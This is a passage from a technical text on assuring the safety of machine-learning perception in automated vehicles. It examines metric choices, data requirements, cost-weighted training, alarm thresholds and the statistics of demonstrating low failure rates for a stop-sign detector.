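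The score depends on choices that the requirement leaves open. Hawkins does not state an IoU threshold, and some teams average the results for ten thresholds between 0.50 and 0.95, which gives a lower score than using 0.50 alone. Hawkins asks for a mAP of 0.90 "in detecting a stop sign", so the average should cover only that class. If a team instead averaged over 43 classes of sign and scored 0.93 on 42 of them, it would report a mAP of 0.91 even if its detector never found a stop sign.

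A more serious problem is that detectors that fail in different ways can have the same average precision, even when everyone calculates it the same way. Suppose two detectors are tested on 900 stop signs. The first finds 810 with no false reports but misses the other 90 at every confidence cut-off. The second finds all 900 but also makes 100 false reports, spread evenly over its range of confidence. Both have an average precision of 0.90. Oksuz and colleagues illustrate the same point with three detectors whose curves differ greatly although their average precision is equal.

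The cautious detector meets the model requirement but fails the frame requirement from which Hawkins derived it, because it finds 90 per cent of the signs instead of 95. Other detectors can do the same. Precision never exceeds 1, so the area under the curve cannot exceed the highest recall that the detector reaches, and a score of 0.90 guarantees a recall of only 0.90. Even that recall may require a cut-off too low to use in a vehicle. Hawkins says that the team must justify its threshold against all three safety requirements, but he does not justify 0.90 in this way.

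A better composite score would not solve this. Oksuz and colleagues propose one that takes fuller account of location:

LRP = (sum of the location errors of the true positives + FP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN)

If every correct box is perfectly placed, the cautious detector scores 90 / 900 and the eager one 100 / 1,000, so both have an LRP error of 0.10. But the LRP error splits into separate components for location, false reports and misses, which the team could use to distinguish the two detectors. The team could get the same benefit by testing missed and false signs separately, at the cut-off the vehicle will use, and keeping mAP for rough comparisons during development. During training and model selection, the team would decide how heavily to weigh one kind of error against the other.

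The step from metres to IoU is even weaker. Suppose a sign 80 metres away is 20 pixels wide and high, and the detector draws a 19-by-19-pixel box inside the correct one. The IoU is 361/400, or about 0.90, which is a close match. But if the vehicle infers distance from the size of the box, it will place the sign 84 metres away, an error of 4 metres where the requirement allows 1.2. Near the vehicle, IoU can be low even when the position error is acceptable. A box that is off to the side by the full width of a 0.75-metre sign has an IoU of 0, although its position error is well within 1.2 metres.

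Hawkins wants the team to calculate distances from the video and show that any IoU low enough to violate the mAP requirement also violates the distance requirement, which would show that the mAP requirement is not too strict. To establish safety, the team must show the converse, that whenever the position is wrong by more than 1.2 metres, the IoU is low enough for the evaluation to count an error. The 19-pixel box is a counterexample to this. A map or a second sensor could supply a better distance, but the team would then have to test the combination, since the detector's score alone would no longer be enough to show that the position is accurate enough.

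### Five requirements on the data

The model must reach its required score in poor conditions as well as in clear weather. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of ambient light, obscuration (none, 10 per cent or 50 per cent of the sign) and damage. He calls the list simplified, and it has no entry for snow, though a sign half covered by snow would count as obscured. Most of the levels are words such as "low" and "high", so two people could assign the same rainy street to different levels.

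From the two model requirements, Hawkins derives requirements on the data under four headings:

- **Relevance** is how well the data represent the vehicle and the place where it will drive. The images must resemble those from the vehicle's own camera, and the signs in them must be ones found on UK roads.
- **Accuracy** concerns the labels. Each box must contain the whole sign, including any part that something hides.
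- **Balance** concerns the number of samples per class. There must be equally many for each sign in the UK regulations.
- **Completeness** is coverage of the operating conditions. The data must include every viable combination of the listed features.

The example then uses about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign, all from German roads. The team accepts a different camera from the vehicle's because its resolution is identical and its performance comparable. It removes signs that do not exist in Britain, trains its annotators to label partly hidden signs, and checks a random sample of the bounding boxes. It merges rare warnings about particular kinds of wildlife into one class and discards surplus speed limit signs. It has too few images of heavy rain, so it adds synthetic ones. It creates fog with a simple formula and glare and rain with generative AI, and people check a sample for realism.

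Some of these measures do not fully meet the requirements. Deleting signs that are not used in Britain still leaves out the British signs that Germany lacks, and the UK regulations define far more than 43 signs. Merging the wildlife warnings evens out the counts, but the model can then no longer distinguish them. The team would also have to consider that British traffic drives on the left, so many signs appear on the other side of the image. These problems may not affect stop signs much, since the two countries use nearly the same one, but a reviewer would have to judge the effect on each class.

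Completeness is the most demanding requirement. The listed features allow 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Divided evenly, 52,000 images would give about 30 for each combination, but Hawkins calls for the features to be represented for all classes. With 43 classes, there are about 74,000 cells, each a combination of features and a class, which is more than the number of images. Excluding impossible combinations helps, but many cells will hold one image, a synthetic image or none. A person can check whether synthetic rain looks right, but testing whether the network responds to it as it would to real rain requires images of real rain.

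Balanced test data can overstate a detector's precision, because precision depends on how common signs are. Suppose a detector finds 95 per cent of signs and reports a false one in 1 per cent of empty frames. On 1,000 frames with a sign and 1,000 without, it makes 950 correct reports and 10 false ones, for a precision of 99 per cent. On a road where only one frame in 101 contains a sign, it makes 1,000 false reports for every 950 correct ones, and precision falls to 49 per cent. Hawkins does not want the verification data balanced like the development data. The verification data also should not simply match how often each case occurs on the road, because it would then include too few of the dangerous cases. A team therefore needs to report results separately for each condition.

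The team sets aside 20 per cent of the images in each class for internal testing. If each physical sign contributes 30 successive frames, the 52,000 images show only about 1,700 different signs, and a random choice of frames will put nearly every sign in both the training and the test data. Engineers in the car industry have met this problem, which is called data leakage. One, interviewed for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026), had pooled the images from several vehicles and split them at random, 70 per cent for training and 30 for validation. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) describes an experiment in which moving leaked images into a clean split of an automotive dataset raised the mAP by more than 12 per cent at each of the first two steps. An increase of that size would lift a detector from 0.81 to just above 0.90, so leakage alone could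 take it past the threshold. The remedy is to keep all frames of one sign in the same part of the data, as *Sparks of Explainability* does with its railway sequences.

### The haze test

To build the model, the team starts from a network previously used in an autonomous truck and trains many variants. It keeps those that meet both model requirements on the internal test data, chooses among them based on the trade-off between missed signs and false detections, and records its reasons in a log. People outside the development team then assemble the verification data. They add images from the extremes of the listed ranges and combinations that human drivers find hard, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

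Hawkins expects fog to be the hardest condition for the vehicle's camera. To find out how much the model can bear, he uses a method from Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*. It adds artificial haze to an image by mixing every pixel x with a haze colour C:

x′ = (1 − ε)·x + ε·C

ε is the fraction of haze in each pixel, from 0 (the image is unchanged) to 1 (the image is a single flat colour). The software finds the critical value of ε, at which the answer changes from right to wrong, by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. The selected model, "Model 3b", keeps an mAP of 0.9 up to ε = 0.5.

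This number is not enough to tell whether the model has passed. The requirement lists fog levels of none, low, medium and high, but Hawkins does not say which level corresponds to 0.5. He also wants the component to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but the test includes no human drivers.

A rough calculation gives the value a physical meaning. In uniform fog, the share of a sign's light that reaches the camera falls exponentially with the distance d. Meteorologists define visibility V, in essence, as the distance at which 5 per cent remains, so

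ε = 1 − e^(−3d/V)

For a sign at 80 metres, ε = 0.5 corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres, fairly light fog. When visibility is 100 metres, the same sign has an ε of 0.91, and ε does not fall to 0.5 until the vehicle is 23 metres away, which is far too late to stop at 20 metres per second. DeepCert's formula also applies the same haze to the whole image, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. Paterson and colleagues call ε a proxy for density and acknowledge that realistic haze needs a more complex model.

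Their own experiments concern an easier task. They tested classifiers on images of 32 by 32 pixels, each showing one speed-limit sign, so the networks did not have to find the sign in a street scene. They reported accuracy, whereas Hawkins reports mAP, a measure for detectors. One of their classifiers has the same name as Hawkins's model, 3B. Hawkins does not say whether they are the same model, but if they are, his curve shows how well a network classifies cropped signs. Street scenes with labelled signs are scarcer than cropped signs, and *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark* contains only 900 such scenes.

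The DeepCert results support testing in bad conditions. Model 3A was more accurate than 3B on clear images, at 98.8 per cent against 98.4, but 3B was better once the haze level ε exceeded about 0.7. A team that chose by clear images alone would have picked the worse model for thick haze. Both networks also assigned a blank image to one class of speed limit, so signs in that class still counted as correct when haze hid them completely. This made the class seem almost immune to haze.

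### Traceability, and what the system designers get back

The main benefit of such a chain is traceability. ISO/PAS 8800 requires data requirements to be linked to the AI system's safety requirements. A team that finds it has too few images of heavy rain can follow the links from the completeness requirement to the robustness requirement, and then to a vehicle that fails to stop at a junction. This gives the team a safety argument against cutting the data collection budget. An engineer who learns of a new hazard, such as snow, can also use the links to find which conditions, images and tests have to change. The links later form part of the argument in the safety case.

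Each translation in the chain loses some meaning. "Missed signs per 1,000 miles" refers to events that can hurt people. "Ninety-five per cent of frames" no longer distinguishes one sign missed throughout from many signs missed briefly, and "mAP of 0.90" no longer distinguishes missed signs from false ones. "Haze of 0.5" does not specify a distance. A documented link between two requirements shows that somebody derived one from the other, but not that a model which meets the lower requirement also meets the higher one, and the cautious detector shows that it may not. The team can check this directly by running the finished detector with the tracking and decision software on recorded approaches to real signs and counting the signs at which the vehicle would not have stopped. ISO/PAS 8800 allows for such a check, since it requires validation of the AI system inside the larger system.

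Some shortfalls will remain after training. ISO/PAS 8800 requires the team to identify requirements that the AI system does not fully meet, or meets for only some inputs, and to report these known insufficiencies to the engineers responsible for the larger system. Those engineers can ask for more data, change the design or renegotiate the requirements. Hawkins mentions the option of operating only up to a certain level of fog.

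The ML team has to report the model's limits in terms that the system designers can use. The designers can do little with "mAP falls below 0.9 beyond a haze of 0.5". But if the ML team reports that it has evidence for reliable detection only within 23 metres when visibility is 100 metres, the designers can calculate a safe speed. If detection takes two-thirds of a second and the vehicle then brakes gently, it could travel at about 10 metres per second, half its speed in clear weather. The designers could write this into the operational design domain as a speed limit for fog, or exclude such fog from the domain.

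Either decision creates new requirements elsewhere. The vehicle must now measure visibility and respond safely if fog thickens during a journey. In Hawkins's design, the software that prepares the images may reject those that are too dark or too noisy and trigger a safe state. A similar check for fog would need its own limit on missed and false alarms, which its designers would have to derive from the hazard, as the detector's designers did.

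## Training and choosing a model by harm instead of average error

A speed limit for fog reduces the harm from errors that a finished model still makes. The team can also influence which errors the model makes by training and selecting it differently. The safety requirements set separate limits on missed and false detections, but the training algorithm only minimizes a loss function, which is usually an average that counts every example equally.

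### Why an average tolerates rare errors

ML researchers call this average the empirical risk, which is misleading in a safety context. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) points out that the loss is an abstract distance between the model's answer and the correct one, whereas safety concerns harm to people.

Suppose the training data contain 10,000 stop signs, 9,800 of them on quiet residential streets and 200 where a side road meets a fast main road. Lowering the miss rate on the quiet streets by one percentage point removes 98 misses, while the same reduction at the main roads removes only two. Where the network can't improve both, the training algorithm will therefore favour the quiet streets. One candidate model misses 60 quiet-street signs and 40 main-road signs, and another misses 130 and 10. The first has the lower overall miss rate, 1.0 per cent against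 1.4, so a team that chooses by miss rate will keep it. But if a miss at a main road does 50 times as much harm, the first model's misses cause 60 + 40 × 50 = 2,060 units of harm and the second's only 130 + 10 × 50 = 630.

The team can build this difference into the loss:

L_w(θ) = (1/n) · Σ w(sᵢ) · ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ )

As before, n is the number of training examples, xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its correct label, f(xᵢ; θ) is the output of a network with parameters θ, and ℓ is the loss on one example. The new symbols are sᵢ, the example's scenario, and w(sᵢ), the severity of an error in that scenario. With a weight of 1 for quiet streets and 50 for main roads, the 200 main-road signs account for slightly more than half of the total weight.

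*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) goes further by giving each example its own cost. It compares ways of using these costs, including training only on the 30, 50 or 70 per cent of examples with the highest costs.

Large weights on a few examples reduce the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted examples that would be as informative as the weighted set. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates it as (Σw)² / Σw². For the 10,000 signs it gives about 770, because 200 of them carry much of the total weight. If those 200 come from a few junctions, the network may learn the junctions instead of the signs. Fixing this would take more images of main roads rather than a larger weight.

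Weighting errors by severity also doesn't ensure that a model works well in rare conditions. A missed sign at a given junction is about as dangerous in snow as in sunshine, so both errors get about the same weight. If snow is rare enough, a model that minimises total expected harm can still perform badly in it.

### A target for every scenario

The National Academies find that today's ML components do not meet the standards for safety-critical systems, because the statistics behind them give too little weight to rare events, which the Academies regard as a basic defect, and because nothing guarantees that a component will perform equally well in all the conditions it encounters. They want components redesigned to keep a verified level of accuracy throughout the operational domain.

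Their scenario-based approach starts with a catalogue that divides the operational domain into an exhaustive set of scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing or merging onto an expressway. A scenario may also specify the weather and whether parked vehicles or cyclists are present. For each scenario and each ML component, the designers specify how much training data they need and how it must vary. They require much lower error rates where the harm would be more severe, and use cost-sensitive learning, such as the weighted loss, to reach them. The verification team then measures the error rate in each scenario. The accuracy target is a compromise between the cost of more data, the errors that remain, and the cost of dealing with those errors elsewhere in the design.

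A limit for each scenario is stricter than a weight. Training can lower the weighted loss by making the model better on main roads and worse in snow, but a team that has set a limit for snow will reject that model. The team can then raise the weight on snow, collect more winter images and train again.

The approach depends on a manageable catalogue of scenarios. Even the simplified list of conditions for the British traffic-sign detector produced 1,728 combinations, and a team can't measure a low error rate from 30 images of a combination. Broader scenarios contain more images, but their average error can hide a dangerous special case. The National Academies list new learning algorithms for this kind of training as an open research problem. They also want public datasets that quantify the severity of harm in each scenario.

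### Setting the alarm threshold

A team can also change the balance of errors without retraining. For each object it examines, the detector gives a probability p that the object is a stop sign, and the team chooses the value of p above which the vehicle reacts. Let c_F be the cost of a false alarm and c_M the cost of a miss, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Reporting a sign has an expected cost of (1 − p) · c_F, and staying silent has an expected cost of p · c_M. The detector should report a sign when silence would cost more:

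p · c_M > (1 − p) · c_F

which rearranges to

p > c_F / (c_F + c_M)

If a miss and a false alarm do equal harm, the probability threshold for braking is 0.5. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01, so the vehicle should brake for an object that has a 2 per cent chance of being a hazard.

The table follows an invented detector that has examined 103,200 roadside objects, 1,070 of them stop signs.

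| Probability given by the detector | Objects | Stop signs | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 1,000 | 980 | 20 |
| 0.20 | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| 0.02 | 2,000 | 40 | 1,960 |
| 0.0001 | 100,000 | 10 | 99,990 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector reports only the objects in the top row. It misses 90 signs and raises 20 false alarms, for a total cost of 90 × 99 + 20 = 8,930. At 0.01, it reports the top three rows, misses 10 signs and raises 2,140 false alarms, for a total cost of 3,130. The cost falls by almost two-thirds, but the detector raises 107 times as many false alarms and only a third of its reports are correct.

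This calculation assigns the same harm to every false alarm. In a real vehicle, however, passengers may switch off a system that brakes for advertising boards every few minutes, and they would then lose all of its protection.

The formula also requires calibrated probabilities. A detector is calibrated if about 2 per cent of the objects to which it gives a probability of 0.02 are stop signs, and likewise for other probabilities. Raw network outputs often need correcting. Platt scaling, one method that the National Academies describe, passes the output through a curve with two adjustable parameters, so it needs little data. However, the data must resemble what the vehicle will encounter. Errors in small probabilities also matter because the threshold is low. If the detector gives snow-covered signs a probability of 0.005 when the true figure is 0.05, the vehicle will ignore them.

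Weighting the loss and lowering the threshold can duplicate each other. Suppose the team multiplies the loss on every stop sign by 99 and uses the logarithmic loss common for classifiers. A network that would have given the calibrated probability p will now tend towards

q = 99p / (99p + 1 − p)

When p is 0.01, q is 0.5, so the weighted network with the ordinary threshold of 0.5 makes the same decisions as the unweighted network with a threshold of 0.01. But if the ML engineers weight the loss and the safety engineers, unaware of this, also lower the threshold to 0.01, the vehicle will brake for anything with a true probability above about 0.0001, as though a miss were 9,801 times as bad as a false alarm. *Instance-Level Costs* avoids this duplication by keeping the threshold at 0.5 when it weights the loss.

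Any experiment on weighting therefore has to distinguish between weights that improve a model's predictions and weights that only make it raise more alarms. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) reports this distinction unusually openly. Its weights increase when a robot moves fast, is close to obstacles or has degraded sensors, and they reduced the total cost of missed events from 313 to 82. But when the compared models had equal false-alarm rates, their scores for catching severe events were 0.986 and 0.984. Most of the fourfold improvement came from a threshold that raised more alarms, which the team could have set without special training.

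### What the driving experiments found

Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, trained two pedestrian detectors, RetinaNet and FCOS, on street scenes from the public nuScenes dataset. They gave each pedestrian a criticality κ between 0 and 1. Two-thirds of it depends on how soon the vehicle and the pedestrian could collide, and one-third on the distance between them. They then put κ into the focal loss, a common loss for detectors:

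loss = −α · (1 − p)^(γ − κ) · log p

Here p is the probability the detector assigns to the correct answer, α is a constant, and γ, set to 2, controls how quickly the loss shrinks once the detector is right. Ordinary focal loss has no κ. Subtracting κ keeps the loss larger for pedestrians in danger.

Critical pedestrians were those within 20 metres whom the vehicle could hit within 1.7 seconds. RetinaNet's recall for them rose from 0.881 to 0.906 and FCOS's from 0.918 to 0.950, while average precision for all pedestrians barely changed. But the validation data contained only 159 critical pedestrians, so RetinaNet detected about four more of them and FCOS about five more. Setting γ to 1 for every pedestrian, regardless of danger, gave RetinaNet the same result to within about one pedestrian but made FCOS much worse.

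The gains may be small because the formula gives most of the extra weight to pedestrians the detector was already finding. At κ = 1, a pedestrian whom the detector recognises with a probability of 0.9 counts ten times as much as before, but one with a probability of 0.1 counts only 1.1 times as much. Lyssenko and colleagues also left the weighting of false alarms to future work.

Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, weight the parts of an object instead. If a detector places the near end of a truck too far away, the vehicle may brake too late, whereas an error at the far end matters less. Their loss weights each point of the object by

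(distance to the object's centre / distance to the point)^α

where α is now an exponent that sets how strongly nearness counts. For a truck centred 10 metres away and α = 4, a point at 7 metres counts about four times as much as the centre.

They added this loss to SparseDrive, a network that detects objects and plans the vehicle's path, and averaged the results over ten training runs. The share of planned paths that led to a collision fell from 0.111 to 0.078 per cent, a reduction of nearly 30 per cent, or about one path in 3,000. The ordinary detection score fell by about one point. The test compared plans with recorded traffic, so no vehicle drove them and other drivers could not react.

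Training for safety doesn't always reduce ordinary accuracy. When Liao and colleagues fine-tuned two stand-alone camera detectors, PGD and PETR, with the same loss, both the safety score and the ordinary scores were slightly higher than after equally long training on the usual loss.

| Model | Safety measure, before and after | Ordinary measure, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | Recall of critical pedestrians: 0.881, 0.906 | Average precision: 0.441, 0.440 |
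| FCOS | Recall of critical pedestrians: 0.918, 0.950 | Average precision: 0.476, 0.474 |
| SparseDrive | Planned paths with a collision: 0.111%, 0.078% | Detection score: 52.43, 51.46 |
| PETR | Safety-oriented score: 64.10, 64.79 | Detection score: 52.07, 52.52 |

A team that can't retrain its models can still use a safety measure to choose between them. Liao and colleagues use a score that penalises a detector for placing an object too far away but allows placing it too near. Across models in simulated driving, this score had a correlation of 0.925 with the collision rate, compared with 0.699 for mean average precision. Two detectors, PGD and BEVFusion, did well on the usual measures but worse on the part of the score that measures placement. The group that designed the score also measured the correlation, so a test in another group's simulator would be better evidence.

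Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, multiply how urgently a vehicle needs to detect an object by how severe a collision with it would be. In one of their scenes, the detector misses a car that is about to hit the vehicle from the left. Over 28 frames, their object safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93. They simulated the detector to produce such misses on purpose. The scene therefore shows that F1 can stay high despite a fatal error, but not that using their score to choose between two real detectors would lead to the safer one.

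Most errors are far less serious. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, found that between 65 and 93 per cent of errors on two driving datasets fell below their thresholds for criticality. They score false alarms by the speed that the vehicle would lose and misses by the hardest braking needed to avoid a collision. In the simplest case, a stationary object at distance R, the required deceleration is

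a = v² / (2(R − v·t))

where v is the vehicle's speed and t its reaction time. At 20 metres per second and with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a car that the detector finds at 80 metres requires 2.7 metres per second squared, and one that it finds at 40 metres requires 5.9. A safety engineer can compare these figures with what the brakes can do, which is impossible with an abstract score. Kaul and colleagues recommend their measures for screening errors and do not consider them a substitute for tests in which the whole vehicle responds.

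### Uncertainty that weights cannot remove

All these methods assume that the team knows roughly what the vehicle will meet. Varshney and Alemzadeh object that safety requires reducing epistemic uncertainty as well as expected harm. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, including ignorance of the probabilities themselves.

They describe several sources of this uncertainty. One is distribution shift, especially when nobody can find out the right distribution. Another is that even data from the right distribution may leave large regions empty because such cases are rare. In those regions, the model's answer depends on the kind of function the team chose to fit, with no evidence to support it. Finally, an average describes a long run of cases, but a particular vehicle meets a limited number and can do much worse.

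A severity weight multiplies the loss only on examples in the training data. If the data contain no snow-covered sign at a main road, a weight of 50 or 5,000 for that scenario has no effect, because the total loss has no term for it to multiply.

Varshney and Alemzadeh treat risk and epistemic uncertainty separately. Some decision theorists argue instead that probabilities can express every kind of uncertainty, so the team should estimate how likely each possible distribution is and minimise expected harm over all of them. This gives the team a consistent rule, but the team needs another source for those probabilities because it can't estimate them from the dataset without snow.

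A more practical response is to choose a model that performs acceptably over a range of distributions. Suppose one detector misses 0.1 per cent of clear signs and 10 per cent of snow-covered ones, and another misses 0.3 per cent and 2 per cent. The first misses fewer signs overall if snow covers less than about 2.4 per cent of them. If the share could be anywhere from 1 to 20 per cent, the first detector's overall miss rate could reach 2.1 per cent and the second's 0.6 per cent, so a cautious team would choose the second. Varshney and Alemzadeh compare such methods to safety margins in mechanical engineering. The National Academies also want training methods that keep risk below a tolerable level across a range of distributions, but warn that a single model trained this way may be so conservative that it performs poorly. The protection also covers only the range of distributions the team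 specified.

### A safety decision in a configuration file

In the safety process, a named person decides which risks are acceptable and signs the decision. Weighted training moves part of that decision into the training program's settings. *Risk-Calibrated Learning* (2026), which concerns medical AI, multiplies the loss by 1 for a confusion it considers safe, by α for a false positive, and by β, which is at least as large as α, for a critical miss. It treats α and β as hyperparameters, the settings that ML teams routinely adjust to improve a score. A team that adjusted β this way would be using benchmark results to decide how bad a missed disease is.

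Some judgements are built into a metric's formulas, where they are harder to spot than a single number. The severity formula that Gamerdinger and colleagues use for pedestrians includes age, because older people are more likely to die or suffer serious injury. An impact at 50 km/h has a severity of about 0.64 for a 40-year-old and 0.74 for an 80-year-old. This may be medically sound, but people outside the ML team should discuss whether to rank detectors partly by the age of the people they miss. The same metric multiplies the worst miss by 16 and the next worst by 4. However, the published instructions sort the misses in increasing order, which, read literally, would apply the 16 to the least harmful one, and a reviewer who sees only the final score would have no reason to notice this.

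Ordinary training also involves a judgement of this kind, since equal weights count a missed sign and a false alarm as equally bad. There is no neutral figure to use instead. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that the public accepts hundreds of thousands of deaths a year on the roads but only tens in commercial aviation. The severity scores from an FMEA can't serve as the weights either, because they are only ranks.

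The team can at least make the choice visible by writing the cost ratio into the safety requirements, linking it to the hazard, and having a safety engineer approve any change. The engineer should review results at several ratios before approving one, since few people can judge a ratio of 99 on its own. For the invented detector in the table, lowering the ratio from 99 to 40 raises the threshold from 0.01 to 0.024, which reduces false alarms from 2,140 to 180 but increases missed signs from 10 to 50.

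## How much testing can show about a failure rate

Once a team has trained a detector and set its threshold, it has to show that the detector meets its requirement, such as missing at most one stop sign in 5,000. Engineers rely heavily on design and code reviews to check ordinary software, but for a large neural network they have little except testing. Mathematical proofs can sometimes guarantee that small changes to an image will not change a network's output, but the National Academies find that these proofs cover only a few kinds of change and do not scale to large networks.

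### Which software methods carry over

In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) examined the 75 techniques in the software part of the standard's 2011 edition. Of these, 34 apply to single units of software and the rest to the architecture that connects them. They assumed that a team would use ML only inside a unit, and asked whether each technique would work unchanged, need adapting, or make no sense for a trained model.

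| Technique | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing at boundary values | Works unchanged | Needs only inputs and outputs |
| Guessing likely errors and testing for them | Works unchanged | Needs only inputs and outputs |
| Fault injection | Works unchanged | Testers can cut links or alter weights at random |
| Walk-through of the code with colleagues | Needs adapting | Nobody can read a network line by line |
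| Ban on using a variable name twice | Makes no sense | A network has no variable names |

About 40 per cent of the unit-level techniques make no sense for ML, because they are rules for program code. That percentage doesn't measure how much assurance a team loses, since some of these rules, such as the ban on repeated names, probably prevent few accidents. The rating "works unchanged" is also sometimes too generous. For example, a tester can try speeds just above and below a limit, but an image of a stop sign has no obvious boundary to test. More seriously, the highly recommended techniques that carry over belong mostly to the lower integrity levels, so they help least with the riskiest systems.

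Salay and colleagues want the standard to state the purpose of each technique. For example, instead of a rule about names, it could require any accepted method of making an implementation clearer. A follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), adapts the requirements in the standard's software part for models trained on labelled data and adds new ones where it finds gaps. Salay and colleagues also recommend partial specifications where a full one is impossible, such as a check that rejects any "pedestrian" more than 9 feet tall.

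### Failure rates for hardware and software

IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard from which ISO 26262 derives, gives each safety integrity level a band of failure rates. Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, list the upper limits:

| Level | Failures per use | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |
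| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |

The limits per use are for functions that a system needs at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown. The hourly limits are for functions it needs more often. A vehicle that averages 30 mph and meets 50 stop signs per 1,000 miles passes 1.5 signs an hour, so the hourly limits apply to its stop sign detector. A detector that misses one sign in 5,000 would miss three in 10,000 hours, which is 30 times the hourly limit for SIL 1. The same detector would reach SIL 3 if the limits per use in the first column applied.

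Goldman and Tsotsos compare such limits with the error rates of image classifiers. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) proposes hourly limits for an ML component, taken from a specification for safety-related sensors. In IEC 61508, however, teams compare these limits with calculated rates of random hardware failure. Software failures are systematic, so a team normally earns an integrity level for software by following a prescribed process. Even a program built with every technique for SIL 4 need not have a measured failure rate, although the standard also lets teams use statistics from past operation as evidence.

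ML teams routinely measure error rates. This seems like an advantage over ordinary software, because a measured rate could replace a judgement about whether a careful process produced a safe program. How useful the measurement is depends on how low a rate a test can establish.

### Three divided by the rate

Suppose the detector's true miss rate is p. If the trials are independent, the probability that it passes n signs without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, engineers choose n so that a detector exactly at the limit would have only a 5 per cent chance of such a perfect run:

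(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 / p

To show a limit of one miss in 5,000, the detector must get 15,000 different signs right in a row. The same rule applies to hours of operation. Showing a limit of one failure per 10,000 hours takes 30,000 failure-free hours, which a fleet of 1,000 vehicles running day and night would complete in 30 hours. For a limit of one failure per 10 million hours, the same fleet would need 30 million failure-free hours, which would take nearly three and a half years.

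"95 per cent confidence" means that a system whose failure rate is above the limit would have at most a 5 per cent chance of running this long without a failure (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*). It does not mean that the system is 95 per cent likely to be within the limit.

Good detectors can also easily fail the test. One that misses one sign in 10,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of getting through 15,000 signs without a miss. Even a detector ten times better than required fails about one time in four. A larger test that allows some misses is less likely to fail a good detector. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the example of a stop-sign detector that may miss 0.2 per cent of images, with a required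 confidence of 99.99 per cent. With 100,000 test images, the detector passes if it misses fewer than 149. A test of about 4,600 images with no misses would support the same claim, but a detector with half the permitted miss rate would almost never pass it, while it would nearly always pass the larger test.

### Conditions that the test cannot check

The calculation holds only if the trials are independent, the system stays the same, and the trials are representative of future use, which is the hardest condition to meet. Thirty frames of the same sign are closer to one trial than to thirty, and strictly speaking, the count starts again after an update.

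Suppose a detector misses one clear sign in 10,000 and one snow-covered sign in 50. If snow covers one sign in 1,000 during the test, the overall miss rate is about one in 8,300, which is within the limit. In a month when snow covers 5 per cent of signs, the same network misses about one in 900, more than five times the limit. The test result was correct for the test conditions, and testing another million signs in those conditions would make it more precise without bringing it closer to the miss rate in the snowy month.

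Goldman and Tsotsos argue that this problem undermines nearly all testing on held-out images. A margin of error is valid for a sample chosen at random. People who build image datasets instead choose categories and fill each with whatever pictures they can find. Statisticians call this quota sampling, and it gives reliable results only under conditions that are hard to verify, such as a nearly random choice within each category. Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that larger datasets will not help and that evaluators should instead examine how a model reaches its decisions.

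Their conclusion goes too far for some products. They accept that all the X-rays taken at one hospital in a year could serve as a random sample for that hospital, if its X-rays change little from year to year. A manufacturer could similarly record randomly chosen journeys on the routes where its vehicles will operate. They also stress that any dataset contains only a tiny share of all possible images, but a random sample's precision depends on its size and hardly at all on that share. Their objection is strong against purchased or web-scraped datasets and any claim about next year's roads.

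A sampling plan cannot include things that do not exist yet. Engineers can measure how well a vehicle recognises unfamiliar objects by withholding some known objects from training. As the National Academies point out, the estimate is valid only if the withheld objects resemble the new ones the vehicle will meet later, and nobody can test that before deployment.

### The classical limit

Safety engineers faced a similar problem with ordinary software long before deep learning. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered failure rates of around one per billion hours. The three billion failure-free hours needed to demonstrate such a rate would take one system more than 340,000 years. Combining several programs doesn't avoid this problem, because engineers can multiply the programs' failure rates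 only if they fail independently, and confirming independence at such low rates also takes an infeasible amount of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if engineers begin with no opinion about the failure rate and observe T hours without a failure, the probability of another t hours without one is

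T / (T + t)

After 30,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 30,000 without a failure is one half. Other evidence, such as a record of careful development, can improve the odds, but it probably could not close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

This limit rules out only extreme claims. The computer protection system of the British nuclear power station Sizewell B had a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), showing this takes between 10,000 and 100,000 test demands, which engineers can generate in simulation. The stop-sign requirement of one miss in 5,000 is in the same range. Testing a learned detector on enough signs is therefore feasible, but finding representative signs is harder.

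### Starting from earlier evidence

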